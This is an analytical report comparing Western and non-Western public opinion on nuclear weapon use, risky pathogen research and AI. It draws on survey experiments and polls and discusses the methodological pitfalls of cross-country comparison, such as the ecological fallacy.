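In *The Nuclear Taboo Is a Myth* (2024), Schwartz says these results are incompatible with a taboo, but he accepts that many people have a real but weaker aversion to nuclear use. Although the stories emphasise the benefits of a strike, a large share of respondents reject it.

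None of the targets in Schwartz's stories had nuclear weapons, and he expects lower support for nuclear use when an enemy could retaliate in kind. That drop would reflect fear as much as morality, so an experiment with a nuclear-armed target is a poor test of a taboo, though it may be a better guide to some real wars.

Experiments may also measure something different from ordinary polls. In *Public opinion between rearmament and crisis of the nuclear taboo*, a study of Italians, Battistelli and Farruggia (2025) argue that polls record people's abstract, rational opinions, while experiments put them in a crisis designed to provoke emotion. This could explain how people can support a treaty banning nuclear weapons and then approve of a nuclear strike in a story. If Battistelli and Farruggia are right, neither answer is false, but experiments are a better guide to opinion in a crisis than in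 peacetime, when polls are more useful.

*Nuclear Shibboleths* (2025), an essay in *International Organization*, accepts that surveys have produced impressive, if contested, evidence that moral rules do little to shape public attitudes to nuclear use. Its broader criticism is that theoretical problems limit what this evidence can explain about past and future nuclear use. Tannenwald herself has called the taboo increasingly an elite phenomenon. If so, leaders might feel bound by it even where voters do not.

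### Experiments in other countries

In September 2021, Schwartz gave a version of the laboratory story to more than 650 people in India, recruited online. In this version, a strike on an underground Islamic State laboratory had already happened and had unintentionally killed 1,000 civilians. Of those who read that India had carried out the strike, 55.7% approved. In a similar experiment that June, 53.8% of Americans approved of an American strike.

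This is the closest comparison available between a Western and a non-Western public, because both were given the same story in the same year and recruited by the same firm. But only about 200 people judged each strike, and the comparison has the usual gaps of an online sample.

Americans and Indians differ more on the morality of nuclear use in general than on its use in this scenario. In the 24-country survey of 2023, Americans were 13 percentage points more likely than Indians to strongly reject the idea that nuclear use can be moral. That question did not mention terrorists, so some Americans who rejected nuclear use in principle might still have approved of destroying the laboratory.

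Dill, Sagan and Valentino's *Kettles of Hawks* (2022) extended the American experiments to the UK, France and Israel. Schwartz reports that the American pattern largely held in all three, with majority or near-majority approval when a strike offered a military advantage or saved the country's own soldiers. Israelis' answers are a poor guide to opinion in non-Western countries such as Brazil or Indonesia because Israel, though geographically outside the West, is a close US partner and has fought repeated wars.

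China is a more useful test, because many scholars have expected people there to be unusually restrained. The historian John Fairbank wrote in 1974 that Confucian culture encourages Chinese leaders and people to play down warfare. If he was right, Chinese respondents should approve of nuclear strikes less often than Americans or Israelis. But Foreign Policy's *China’s Nuclear Taboo Isn’t as Strong as It Seems* reports that new research casts doubt on this view. Schwartz includes China among the countries where experiments have found that a majority or near-majority would support their own government using nuclear weapons, under the same conditions as in the US. As in other Chinese surveys, fear of the authorities may have affected the answers.

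South Koreans seem much less willing to use nuclear weapons first than to own them. In a 2020 study by Lauren Sukin, most South Koreans opposed using nuclear weapons first in a conflict with North Korea, even if North Korea had threatened to use its own. Most Americans gave the same answer about a conflict with Russia.

Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco asked Russians about a war with NATO in the Baltic states. According to Schwartz, Russians were significantly more likely to disapprove of a nuclear attack than of a conventional one. Smetana and Onderco ran another experiment after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine because they thought the war and Russia's nuclear threats might have weakened this reluctance. Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too* reports that opinion had stayed stable. Fear of the authorities is a weaker objection to these findings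 than to findings from China, because Russians who disapproved of a nuclear attack were not repeating their government's threats.

These experiments measure how many people approve of using nuclear weapons, what changes their approval, and whether they judge an adversary more harshly than their own country. The evidence on all three is uneven.

| Country | How many approve | What changes approval | Own country compared with an adversary |
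|---|---|---|---|
| India | 56%, for an Indian strike on a terrorist laboratory | Not tested | Lower approval for Pakistan |
| Israel | Majority or near-majority | Military advantage and soldiers' lives, largely as in the US | Not tested |
| China | Majority or near-majority | Military advantage or soldiers' lives | Not tested |
| South Korea | Most oppose first use against North Korea | A North Korean nuclear threat does not produce a majority for first use | Not tested |
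| Russia | Fewer than for a conventional attack on NATO | Little change after the invasion of Ukraine | Not tested |

None of these experiments took place in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia. Pakistan has nuclear weapons and a long conflict with India, but it appears in Schwartz's work only as a country that carries out a strike. It would be especially useful to know how Pakistanis would judge a strike by India or by their own army.

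### Why approval rates cannot be ranked

The American and Indian percentages do not show which public is more willing to use nuclear weapons, because the two groups were judging very different acts. Almost 60% of Americans approved of a strike on Iran that killed 2 million people, while 56% of Indians approved of a strike on a laboratory that killed 1,000.

| | Sagan and Valentino, US | Schwartz, India |
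|---|---|---|
| Target | A city in Iran | A terrorist group's atomic weapons laboratory |
| Benefit | Ending a war and saving 20,000 American soldiers | Making sure that the laboratory is destroyed |
| Civilian deaths | 2 million, intended | 1,000, unintended |
| When people judged it | Before the strike | After the strike |
| Approval | Almost 60% | 56% |

Some of these differences should raise approval in India and others should lower it. The Indian strike kills far fewer civilians, which makes it easier to accept, but the American one saves thousands of the respondents' fellow citizens. People may also find it easier to approve of something that has already happened. Nobody can say how much each difference contributes without giving both publics the same story.

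When Schwartz did give the laboratory story to both Indians and Americans, the Indian figure was two points higher, but even that order is unreliable. He used the story again with Americans in December 2021, and 62.9% approved of an American nuclear strike, which puts the Indian result between the two American ones. With about 200 people in each group, chance alone could produce most or all of the nine-point gap between the two American results.

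Using identical wording does not completely solve the problem either. The Iran story works in the US because Americans regard Iran as an enemy and know it has no nuclear weapons. For Indians the obvious enemy is Pakistan, which could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Replacing Iran with Pakistan would add a fear that Americans in the original experiment did not have, while keeping Iran would mean asking Indians about a country few of them consider a threat.

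The wording of the final question also matters. Sagan and Valentino's figure of nearly 60% is for approval, while Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, asked Americans which option they preferred. Schwartz asked the same Americans both questions and found approval 14 points higher than preference. An experiment that reported approval in Turkey and preference in the UK could therefore make Turks seem 14 points more willing to use nuclear weapons, even if the two publics held the same views.

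### What changes people's minds

Two publics can approve of a nuclear strike at the same rate in a survey and still react differently to events. Suppose that 50% of people in one country approve of a strike however many soldiers it saves. In a second country, 20% approve if it saves 100 soldiers and 80% if it saves 40,000. A survey that mentioned a number between those two might find 50% approval in both countries. But if a war got worse and a strike would save more soldiers, approval would rise in the second country and stay at 50% in the first.

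Slovic and colleagues measured this swing among 2,957 US adults in September and October 2024. They used a version of the Iran story but varied the number of American troops who would die if the ground war continued, setting it at 100, 1,000, 8,000, 20,000 or 40,000. Another version gave no number and mentioned only political tension and public opposition to the war. In each case, half of the respondents read that the bomb would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians and half read that it would kill 2 million.

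| What people read about American troop deaths | Prefer a strike that kills 100,000 | Prefer a strike that kills 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| No number given | 13.8% | 14.8% |
| 40,000 | 50.0% | 35.9% |

Support rose steadily between these extremes. More than 20% of people preferred a nuclear strike even when it would save only 100 soldiers. The number of Iranian dead made little difference until American losses reached 8,000, after which the smaller strike became clearly more popular. Respondents' comments suggest that some were weighing the ratio of Iranians killed to Americans saved. One wrote, "Killing 2 million people to protect 40,000 is not acceptable", then accepted 100,000 deaths to save the same number of Americans.

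People also cared more about preventing all deaths on their own side than about the number of lives saved. A strike that cut American deaths from 8,000 to none received more support than one that cut them from 20,000 to 12,000, though both saved 8,000 soldiers. Slovic and colleagues had predicted this from research on how people value gains and losses, in which people value each additional life less as the total grows.

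The sample was a panel of paid volunteers with roughly equal numbers of men and women and of Democrats and Republicans, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the estimated effect of troop deaths.

Researchers can also lower approval. Schwartz cites experiments in which support fell after people read vivid descriptions of civilian suffering, heard leaders argue against a strike, or considered its environmental damage. Sagan and Valentino have more recently found that Americans' views shift with the arguments they see in press reports, according to *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, published by CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University. Public opinion at the start of a war may therefore be a poor guide to opinion after weeks of news coverage.

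Outside the West, evidence of this kind is mostly limited to Israel and China. Schwartz's Indian experiment kept the death toll and the military benefit fixed, so it cannot show whether Indians would respond to changes in them as Americans do. Most ordinary poll questions have the same limitation. Where only this sort of evidence exists, a high approval rate might come from people who would support a strike in almost any war, or from people who found the particular scenario persuasive.

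Differences within the US are also large enough to make national averages misleading. Across scenarios with different troop losses, 44% of Republicans and 21% of Democrats preferred the strike that would kill 100,000 Iranians. That 23-point gap is more than ten times the gap between Americans and Indians who judged their own country's strike on the laboratory.

### One's own weapons and an enemy's

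A person who regards nuclear use as taboo should condemn it whichever country is responsible. Schwartz tested this in India by changing only the name of the country that attacked the laboratory in the story. Earlier experiments in China, Israel and other countries did not vary the attacker, so India is the only non-Western country with direct evidence.

| Country that carried out the strike | Americans who approved | Indians who approved |
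|---|---|---|
| Respondent's own | 53.8% | 55.7% |
| Ally or partner | 54.3% (France) | 54.5% (US) |
| Pakistan | 43.6% | Probably about 37% |
| Russia | 39.7% | Not asked |

Schwartz doesn't give a figure for Indians' approval of a Pakistani strike, saying only that it was significantly lower than the others. It was probably 37%, because he reports that approval of foreign nuclear strikes ranged from 37% to 54% across his experiments, and no American approval rate was that low. That would be about 19 points below Indians' approval of a strike by India. Americans' approval was 14 points lower for a Russian strike than for an American one. The samples are too small to show that Indians have a stronger double standard than Americans, but both publics clearly have one.

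Schwartz explains this with virtuous violence theory, which holds that people often support violence because they believe it is the right way to protect their group. The group can include allies, so an ally's nuclear strike can seem as moral as one's own. An enemy's strike on the same terrorists protects people just as well, but it seems less moral.

Before running the experiments, he recorded that he expected people to judge an ally more harshly than their own country. He found no such difference and revised his theory to fit the data. The finding about adversaries is stronger evidence for the theory because he had predicted it.

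The finding about allies is also uncertain. Indians' approval of an Indian and an American strike differed by only 1.2 points, but with about 220 people in each group, the 95% margin of error on that difference is roughly nine points (1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 ÷ 220)). Indians could approve of their own country's strike noticeably more often than an American one without this experiment detecting it.

The double standard does not seem to be specific to nuclear weapons. In the December experiment, Americans' approval was 16 points higher for a US nuclear strike than for a Russian one (62.9% to 46.9%), and 23.5 points higher when the strikes were conventional (72.8% to 49.3%). Using nuclear instead of conventional weapons reduced approval by about ten points for the US but only about two for Russia, so Americans mostly objected to Russia using force at all. Schwartz did not run the conventional version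 in India, so Indians' lower approval of Pakistan could also have little to do with nuclear weapons.

Governments have often worried about opinion abroad. John Foster Dulles, US secretary of state in the 1950s, argued that using nuclear weapons over Berlin "would surely cost us our allies". Interviews show that Indian policymakers were very concerned about international reactions during the 1999 Kargil War with Pakistan. Schwartz thinks governments may worry too much about the reactions of allies and partners, since the results show that Americans did not punish France and Indians did not punish the US.

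Many non-Western countries, though, are neither allies nor close partners of the country that might use the weapons. Schwartz also expects people to be less supportive when the target is a country they feel close to. By that reasoning, Indonesians or Egyptians could be much angrier than Indians about an American nuclear strike, particularly one on a Muslim country, and still approve of a strike by a government they saw as on their side.

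## Biosecurity and the scarcity of comparable surveys

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a survey that asks Western and non-Western publics the same questions about risky research on pathogens, so it is unknown whether they want different rules for it. Researchers have compared their views on related subjects, such as infectious disease, trust in scientists and the origin of COVID-19. People outside the West worry more about infectious disease than Westerners do, and less about AI, but we can't infer from this what they want done about laboratories.

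### The nearest study

The closest study is still MacIntyre and colleagues' 2017 survey on dual-use research, which 604 people in Australia and the US completed online. The researchers excluded 52 who worked in medical research, infectious disease research or law enforcement, leaving 274 Australians and 278 Americans.

The researchers chose the US and Australia because the US regulates dual-use research, while Australia gives scientists more freedom. The two publics nevertheless had similar views on engineering flu viruses. Across both countries, 36% found it acceptable at the start of the survey, 28% found it unacceptable and 36% were unsure. After adjusting for sex and education, the difference between Australians and Americans was small enough to be due to chance. The two publics differed more clearly on do-it-yourself biology laboratories, which 13% of Americans and 4% of Australians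 accepted.

Many of these opinions were not firm. Of the 200 people who at first found engineering flu viruses acceptable, only 127 still did after reading background information about the research. Of the 198 who were unsure at first, 73 came to find it unacceptable and 19 acceptable. When opinions shift this easily, a small difference in wording or translation could make people in two countries seem to disagree.

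The study cannot compare Western and non-Western publics because both of its countries are Western. Repeating it in India today would not solve this, because Indians would answer after a pandemic that the Australians and Americans had not yet experienced when surveyed. The samples are also small, at about 275 people per country, so the survey will usually miss a difference of less than 12 percentage points when opinion is evenly split.

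Surveys from outside the West have mostly covered specialists. MacIntyre and colleagues cite a survey of 933 medical students in Pakistan, almost 60% of whom had never heard of dual-use research. Among Australians and Americans the figure was 77%, but medical students ought to know more about the subject than the general public. *The state of biosafety across China's CDC microbiology laboratories* (Niu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed laboratories rather than the public.

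### Worry about infectious disease

There is much better evidence on worry about disease. *International Opinion on Global Threats* (Poushter, Fagan and colleagues, 2025) reports on a survey from January to April 2025, in which Pew asked people in 25 countries whether several things were a major threat, a minor threat or no threat to their country.

| Median share who see a major threat from | 9 middle-income countries | 16 high-income countries | Gap in points |
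|---|---|---|---|
| The spread of infectious diseases | 85% | 53% | 32 |
| Terrorism | 79% | 60% | 19 |
| The condition of the global economy | 75% | 65% | 10 |

The contrast is just as clear between Western and non-Western countries. Majorities saw disease as a major threat in all 12 non-Western countries, including Israel, Japan and South Korea, but in only four of the 13 Western countries (France, Italy, Poland and Spain). So even if people outside the West worry less about AI, they don't worry less about every kind of catastrophe.

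People in middle-income countries were more likely to choose "major threat" for all three dangers in the table, so part of the gap on disease may come from a general tendency to choose the strongest answer. That tendency is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the gap on disease is more than three times the gap on the economy.

Pew's interview methods could also affect the results, since some people may answer differently in person than by phone. Pew interviewed people face to face in all nine middle-income countries, and by phone or online in every high-income country except Israel. But Japanese and South Korean respondents answered by phone, as most Western ones did, and majorities in both countries still called disease a major threat.

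The gap may have been smaller during the pandemic. In nine advanced economies that Pew has surveyed repeatedly, the share who saw disease as a major threat fell from 74% in 2020 to 61% in 2022 and 50% in 2025. In Germany it fell from 55% to 49% and then 28%.

These figures do not measure what people think about laboratory safety. Kenyans, 88% of whom see disease as a major threat, may be thinking of malaria or tuberculosis. Someone who fears disease might want to ban experiments that could start an outbreak, or might want more of them in the hope of better vaccines. The Munich Security Index, which also covers biological weapons, has the same limitation.

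### Trust in scientists and caution about biotechnology

People who trust scientists might be more willing to let them regulate their own experiments. In *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, Cologna et al. (2025) surveyed 71,922 people. In most countries, most people trusted scientists and wanted them to be more involved in society and policymaking. Respondents rated scientists fairly well on integrity but lower on openness. Openness matters for laboratories because outsiders often depend on scientists to report accidents.

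Non-Western countries were at both ends of the ranking. R&D World, a trade publication, lists Egypt, India, Nigeria, Kenya and Australia as the most trusting, with the US 12th, the UK 15th and Sweden 20th. Russia and Ethiopia were among the bottom five. Yang and Ma's reanalysis makes the exact ranks doubtful. R&D World suggests that authoritarian rule may contribute to distrust in the lowest-ranked countries, but Egypt, one of the most trusting, also has a long history of authoritarian rule.

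Trust in scientists would be a poor guide to public opinion on pathogen research, even if surveys measured it perfectly. Scientists disagree about the research, so someone who trusts them could agree with either side. They have argued about it publicly since 2011, when two research groups planned to publish methods for making H5N1 bird flu spread between mammals. Supporters say such work helps prepare for pandemics, while critics consider the risk of an accident or an attack too high. The US government paused funding for some of this research in 2014 and lifted the pause in December 2017.

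Attitudes to biotechnology are a weaker substitute. Pew Research Center's *Science and Scientists Held in High Esteem Across Global Publics* (2020) covers 20 publics, including those of India, Brazil and Russia, and reports that many were ambivalent about food science and other new technologies. The wider survey also found caution about biotechnology and gene editing. But people may object to genetically modified food or to editing human genes for reasons unrelated to outbreaks. The interviews ended in March 2020, before most people had much experience of a pandemic.

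### Pandemic agreements and personal freedom

A question about an international pandemic agreement would be closer to policy. World Health Organization (WHO) member states adopted such an agreement in May 2025, and public trust in the WHO gives some idea of how people might receive it. Morning Consult's *Amid U.S., WHO Probes Into Pandemic’s Origins, Lab Leak Theory Backed* reports polls that the American company ran in eight countries in August 2021. In the US, Canada, Singapore, Argentina, Brazil, Colombia and Mexico, between 55% and 72% of people trusted the WHO to be honest about its investigation into the origin of COVID-19, compared with 36% in Japan.

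In the same polls, support for a US investigation into the pandemic's origins ranged from 58% in Singapore to 82% in Colombia. Many people outside the West therefore supported an inquiry led by a Western government, at least when its most likely target was China. They might feel differently about foreign inspectors in their own country's laboratories, or about a duty to share vaccines.

During COVID-19, researchers also ran experiments on how much freedom people would give up to protect health. In one common design, respondents choose between two hypothetical policies, such as one that lets the government track people's phones and one that protects privacy but leads to more deaths. By varying the number of deaths, researchers can estimate how many more deaths people would accept to keep their privacy, and compare the answers across countries.

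These experiments are more relevant to lockdowns and surveillance than to laboratory safety. A lockdown restricts the respondents themselves, while a ban on risky laboratory experiments restricts a small number of scientists. Someone who values personal freedom highly could oppose lockdowns and support the ban.

Behavior during the pandemic is also hard to interpret. In *Latent Profile Analyses of Explanations About the Origins of SARS-CoV-2*, Peregrino, Kertesz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,831 people in 11 countries in July and August 2021. The share who wore a mask several times a day was 77% in Brazil, 72% in South Africa, 38% in both the US and the UK, and 29% in Japan. Infection rates and rules differed between these countries. The Japanese figure may also be misleading, because someone who keeps a mask on all day could report wearing one once a day.

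### Where people think COVID-19 came from

Polls on the origin of COVID-19 are the most widespread evidence on what people think about laboratories. Scientists have not settled the question, though Peregrino and colleagues describe transmission from animals as the most plausible explanation. People who think the virus escaped from a laboratory presumably believe such accidents can be disastrous.

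Outside China, belief that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory does not separate Western publics from non-Western ones. In August 2021, about half of adults in Argentina, Brazil, Colombia and Japan thought the pandemic began with an accident in a Chinese laboratory, as did 47% of Americans. Canadians and Singaporeans were roughly split between that explanation and natural transmission from animals. Morning Consult's *COVID-19 Lab Leak Theory Finds Public Backing* (2023) reports that about three in five Italians, Chileans and Colombians believed in a leak in spring 2023, compared with just under two in five Germans.

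Chinese respondents gave very different answers. *Is It All a Conspiracy?* (Yang, Luo and Jia, 2021) analysed an online survey of 1,890 unvaccinated adults in China. Only 5.4% tended to agree that the virus came from a research institute in Wuhan, but 41.7% believed to some degree that the US was the more likely source. In a YouGov poll from summer 2020, 31% of Chinese respondents said COVID-19 was first detected in the US, and 52% said China. Official claims, national pride and fear of the authorities could all have affected these answers.

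People who blame a laboratory for COVID-19 also do not necessarily want stricter rules for laboratories. In spring 2023, 62% of US Republicans but only 37% of Democrats believed the virus had leaked from a laboratory, so the answers partly reflect party politics. People who blame a Chinese laboratory may want tighter controls in China and see no need for them at home.

Question wording changes the results a great deal. In March 2020, Pew Research Center (2020) found that 23% of Americans thought the virus had been made deliberately in a laboratory and 6% thought it had been made there by accident. Morning Consult asked about a leak, which could have happened even if nobody made the virus. Peregrino and colleagues cite a US study that let people choose several explanations. About 60% chose transmission from animals and 35% chose biological warfare. The shares for all the explanations added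 up to 131%, so many people chose more than one.

African polls have similar problems. *Misinformation About COVID-19 in Sub-Saharan Africa* reports that more than half of participants agreed with, or were neutral about, a claim that COVID-19 was designed to reduce the world's population. The figure combines believers with people who had no opinion, and the participants were volunteers who found the survey online. Suspicion is also common in Europe, where *Outsciencing the scientists* found that at least a third of respondents in each of seven countries thought the virus had escaped or been released on purpose.

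Western and non-Western publics do differ in their beliefs about an older disease, AIDS. In summer 2020, YouGov asked people in 21 countries whether the virus that causes AIDS was created and spread on purpose, among other questions about conspiracy theories.

| Share who think it definitely or probably true that | AIDS was created and spread on purpose | Drug companies hide harmful effects of vaccines | A single secret group runs the world |
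|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 42% | 55% | 78% |
| Turkey | 40% | 48% | 57% |
| South Africa | 37% | 57% | 68% |
| Greece | 24% | 39% | 56% |
| US | 19% | 33% | 37% |
| UK | 7% | 19% | 28% |
| Denmark | 5% | 14% | 20% |

In countries where more people suspect a man-made virus, more people also tend to believe the other theories. The gap on AIDS may therefore reflect general distrust of powerful institutions or a habit of agreeing with survey statements, rather than views about laboratories. YouGov also notes that its Nigerian sample represents only adults who are online.

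Nigeria also ranked near the top for trust in scientists. Nigerians may trust scientists but distrust the companies and governments that employ them. If so, they could support research while wanting someone independent to supervise it, but no one seems to have surveyed them on this.

### A survey that could settle it

A useful survey would need to cover rich Western countries such as the US and Germany, rich non-Western countries such as Japan and Chile, and poorer non-Western countries such as India, Nigeria and Brazil. Without the rich non-Western countries, researchers could not distinguish the effect of being Western from the effect of being rich. The survey should also include China, because it is central to any international agreement on laboratories.

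Researchers would need to survey about 1,570 people in each of two countries to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference between them at 95% confidence, assuming simple random samples and evenly split opinion (2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.05²). Researchers should interview people in the same way everywhere or, where that is impossible, use two methods in a few countries to measure how much the method affects the answers.

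The questions should describe the research in plain words. Few people know the term "dual-use research", and Chinese law applies "biosecurity" to invasive species and genetic resources as well as laboratories. Respondents should choose between policies rather than agree or disagree with a statement.

| Question | Answers | What varies at random |
|---|---|---|
| Some scientists change viruses so that they spread more easily. This could help prevent a pandemic, but an accident could start one. What should happen to this research in our country? | Ban it; allow it only if an independent body approves each experiment; let research institutions decide; not sure | Half are asked about "other countries" instead of "our country" |
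| Suppose countries agreed to let international inspectors visit every laboratory that works with dangerous viruses, including those in our country. Should our government join? | Join; stay out; not sure | Half first read that inspections could delay work on vaccines |
| If our government had extra money to protect people from disease, what should it spend it on first? | Treating diseases people have now; preparing for new natural outbreaks; preventing laboratory accidents and attacks; not sure | The order of the first three answers |

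The first question would show whether people want the same rules for their own country as for others. If 30% of Indians wanted to ban such research at home but 60% wanted to ban it abroad, half the support for a ban abroad would depend on the laboratory being foreign. The second would test whether people still support inspections when given an argument against them. With 1,570 people per country, the researchers could usually detect an effect of about seven points within one country, or a difference of about ten points between two countries' effects.

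Researchers can run experiments of this kind in very different countries. In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran the same experiment in the US, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected opinion similarly in all four, although overall support for the weapons was highest in China.

Chinese respondents might not feel free to criticise their own laboratories, and a list experiment could reduce that problem. Half of them would see three harmless statements, and the other half would see the same three plus "China should ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous". Each person would report only how many statements they agreed with. If the average was 1.5 in the first half and 1.9 in the second, the difference of 0.4 would mean that about 40% supported a ban, without any individual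 revealing their view.

The third question would help explain the large gap in worry about disease. If Kenyans and Indonesians mostly chose treating existing diseases, their greater worry would have little to do with laboratories. Negotiators could not then count on that worry as support for stricter rules.

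## Is it culture, or wealth, information and threat?

Culture probably explains some of the difference between Western and non-Western publics, but nobody has shown how much. People's values help predict whether they want AI regulated and whether they support action against global risks, but most of the studies that measure values directly took place in the United States. In comparisons between countries, people in individualist societies are less accepting of AI, though much of that pattern disappears when researchers adjust for income, age, education and experience with AI. Nearby threats help explain why most South Koreans favour building nuclear weapons, but not why most Indonesians do.

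### Which values, and how researchers measure them

In 1982, the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people pay most attention to dangers that threaten the kind of society they prefer. Someone who dislikes government interference, for example, has a motive to play down a danger if the remedy is more regulation. Many theories about culture and risk start from this claim, and researchers have since developed several ways to measure what kind of society people prefer.

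| Value | What it means | How researchers measure it | Who gets a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism and collectivism | Whether people put personal autonomy or loyalty to their group first | The Minkov–Kaasa index, which combines answers to World Values Survey questions | Countries |
| Individualism, in American risk research | People should look after themselves without help or interference from society | Agreement with statements | Each respondent |
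| Egalitarianism | Groups that differ in race, gender, wealth or power should be more equal | Agreement with statements | Each respondent |
| Hierarchy | People accept that some have more power than others | Hofstede's "power distance" score, from employees' answers about their managers | Countries |
| Uncertainty avoidance | People feel uncomfortable with unknown or ambiguous situations | Hofstede's score, from employees' answers about stress, company rules and how long they planned to stay | Countries |
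| Tightness | Social norms are strict, and people rarely tolerate anyone breaking them | Agreement with six statements about one's own country | Countries, by averaging |

The two definitions of individualism can lead to opposite classifications of the same person. For example, a Nigerian trader who puts her family's needs before her own but wants the state to leave her business alone is a collectivist by the first definition and an individualist by the second.

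Hofstede calculated his original scores from surveys of IBM employees in the late 1960s and early 1970s. The scores describe countries, so a study that gives every Japanese respondent Japan's score has not measured the respondents' own values.

His scores also match levels of worry about AI poorly. Japan scores 92 on uncertainty avoidance, South Korea 85, the US 46 and Singapore 8. If discomfort with the unknown were the main source of worry about AI, South Koreans should be much more worried than Americans, but they are much less worried. Uncertainty avoidance could still affect how much regulation people want.

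### Values measured in the respondents themselves

The most detailed evidence on AI policy comes from O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* They surveyed 3,524 US adults online in May 2021, asking whether AI should be used, whether it should be carefully managed and whether the government should regulate it. They also measured individualism, egalitarianism, general aversion to risk and scepticism about technology, using four statements for each.

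Their statistical model first used traits such as age, education and politics, along with how much people expected AI to benefit them and society. These explained 8.4% of the variation in support for government regulation, and adding the four values raised the figure to 20.1%. For careful management, the figure rose from 9.0% to 23.5%.

Some of this improvement has little to do with culture. The scepticism scale included the statement "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable". Anyone who agrees is likely to want AI regulated, whatever they think about individuals and society, so individualism and egalitarianism alone must account for less than the full 12 points.

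Expected benefits hardly affected support for regulation. Without them, the model still explained 19.0% of the variation. This fits the finding that many people welcome AI and also want rules for it.

Egalitarians and risk-averse people are usually warier of new technology, but in this survey both tended to be more supportive of AI. If the same value can go with wariness of one technology and support for another in one country, its effect in other countries is hard to predict.

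There is less evidence from outside the West. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* cites research in Taiwan which found that people who respected scientific authority had more positive views of AI. Respect for scientific authority is a narrower attitude than acceptance of hierarchy, though the two may be related.

In a 2020 study of Americans, Brian Rathbun and Rachel Stein found that people who attached moral importance to loyalty, authority and retribution were more willing to approve of nuclear use. Moral values can therefore increase support for a nuclear strike as well as reduce it, and two equally moralistic publics could reach opposite conclusions.

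Religious beliefs may affect all three policies. *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, from the University of British Columbia's psychology department, describes research led by Matthew Billet on how people imagine the end of the world. Nearly a third of 1,409 US respondents believed the world would end in their lifetime. The researchers measured five aspects of these beliefs: how near the end is, whether humans will cause it, whether divine forces will, how much control people have over it, and whether it will be good or bad.

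Respondents who thought the world would end soon and that humans were causing it saw global risks as greater and supported more extreme action against them. Those who thought divine forces were in control were less likely to support prevention. The risks included geopolitical and technological ones, but the published summary does not give separate results for nuclear war, AI and pandemics.

*End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive* tested its questions on Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people without a religion, all living in the US or Canada. American Muslims may not think like Indonesians or Egyptians, so the study suggests a hypothesis about non-Western publics but doesn't test it.

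### Do individual differences matter more than culture?

Wang's *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, which used Hofstede's dimensions and covered 20 countries, seems to count against culture. It reports that social and demographic traits were the main explanation for people's views of AI. Men, younger people and people with more education were more positive.

Culture could still be the cause of differences between countries. Most variation in opinion is among people in the same country, so traits that vary within countries will usually explain more of the total. Suppose 5% of the variation in worry lies between countries, as it did for military AI in the survey by Jungherr and colleagues. Culture could explain all of that 5%, and education could explain 10% of the total. Education would matter more overall, but it would explain none of the gap between two equally educated countries.

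### Countries as stand-ins for cultures

Many studies treat nationality as culture without measuring cultural values. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* compared 52 people in Germany with 60 in China, whom the researchers recruited mostly through friends, relatives and colleagues. Each person rated a random 15 of 71 brief statements about what AI might do within ten years, such as drive cars or decide who gets a loan.

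| Average rating, from -100 to +100 | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 11.9 | 22.2 |
| Risk | 3.5 | 18.4 |
| Benefit | 21.5 | 7.1 |
| Overall value | 19.7 | -11.9 |

All the differences except the one in likelihood were statistically significant. The Germans saw more risk and less benefit in the scenarios than the Chinese participants did, and their overall ratings were lower even after allowing for both. Their more negative view did not come from giving more weight to risk, since their ratings depended about twice as strongly on benefit as on risk (coefficients of 0.72 and -0.34), while the Chinese participants gave the two roughly equal weight (0.48 and -0.46).

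The averages across all 71 scenarios are more trustworthy than the results for any single scenario, because only about a dozen people in each country rated each one. In the scenario closest to AI safety, humans could no longer control AI. The Germans rated its risk at 70 and the Chinese at 7. But the same Germans rated the risk of AI destroying humanity at -21, which suggests that some confused how bad an event would be with how likely it was.

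Even those averages do not show that culture caused the difference. The German and Chinese groups scored almost the same on a general questionnaire about positive attitudes to AI, at 4.32 and 4.34 respectively. The researchers suggest that trust in the Chinese government may explain part of the difference, but they did not measure that trust.

Specific beliefs may be more useful than broad values for explaining differences between publics. Max Planck Society's *How cultural factors shape perceptions of AI in the workplace* describes a survey of more than 10,000 people in 20 countries about AI in six occupations, including doctor, judge and journalist. Fears varied substantially by occupation and country. The researchers predicted this variation from what people thought each job required and how well they thought AI could meet those requirements. A similar study of AI safety could ask whether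 people think governments or companies can control a powerful AI system.

### Why a pattern between countries can mislead

Jackson Lu, Peter Jin and Alexander English reported in 2021 that during COVID-19 people wore masks more in collectivist US states than in individualist ones. They found the same pattern across countries, using one dataset from 29 countries and another from 67. The pattern remained after they adjusted for differences such as population density and how strict government rules were.

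But they scored states and countries for collectivism, not the individual people surveyed about masks, so their results do not show that collectivists wore masks more than individualists living in the same place. Drawing conclusions about individuals from differences between groups is called the ecological fallacy.

In an invented example, two countries each have 100 people. Country A is mostly collectivist, Country B is mostly individualist, and some people in each are worried about AI.

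| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Collectivists | 80 | 20 |
| Individualists | 20 | 80 |
| Worried collectivists | 24 of 80 (30%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Worried individualists | 6 of 20 (30%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| Everyone who is worried | 30% | 50% |

Country A is more collectivist than Country B and less worried, but within each country collectivists and individualists are equally worried. Perhaps Country B recently had a serious AI accident, which worried everyone there equally. If everyone in Country A became an individualist, 30% would still be worried.

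Surveying individuals solves the problem only if analysts first compare people within each country. An analyst who simply combined the two samples would find that 34 of the 100 collectivists were worried (24 + 10), compared with 46 of the 100 individualists (6 + 40). The 12-point gap would look like an effect of collectivism, although it comes entirely from where people live.

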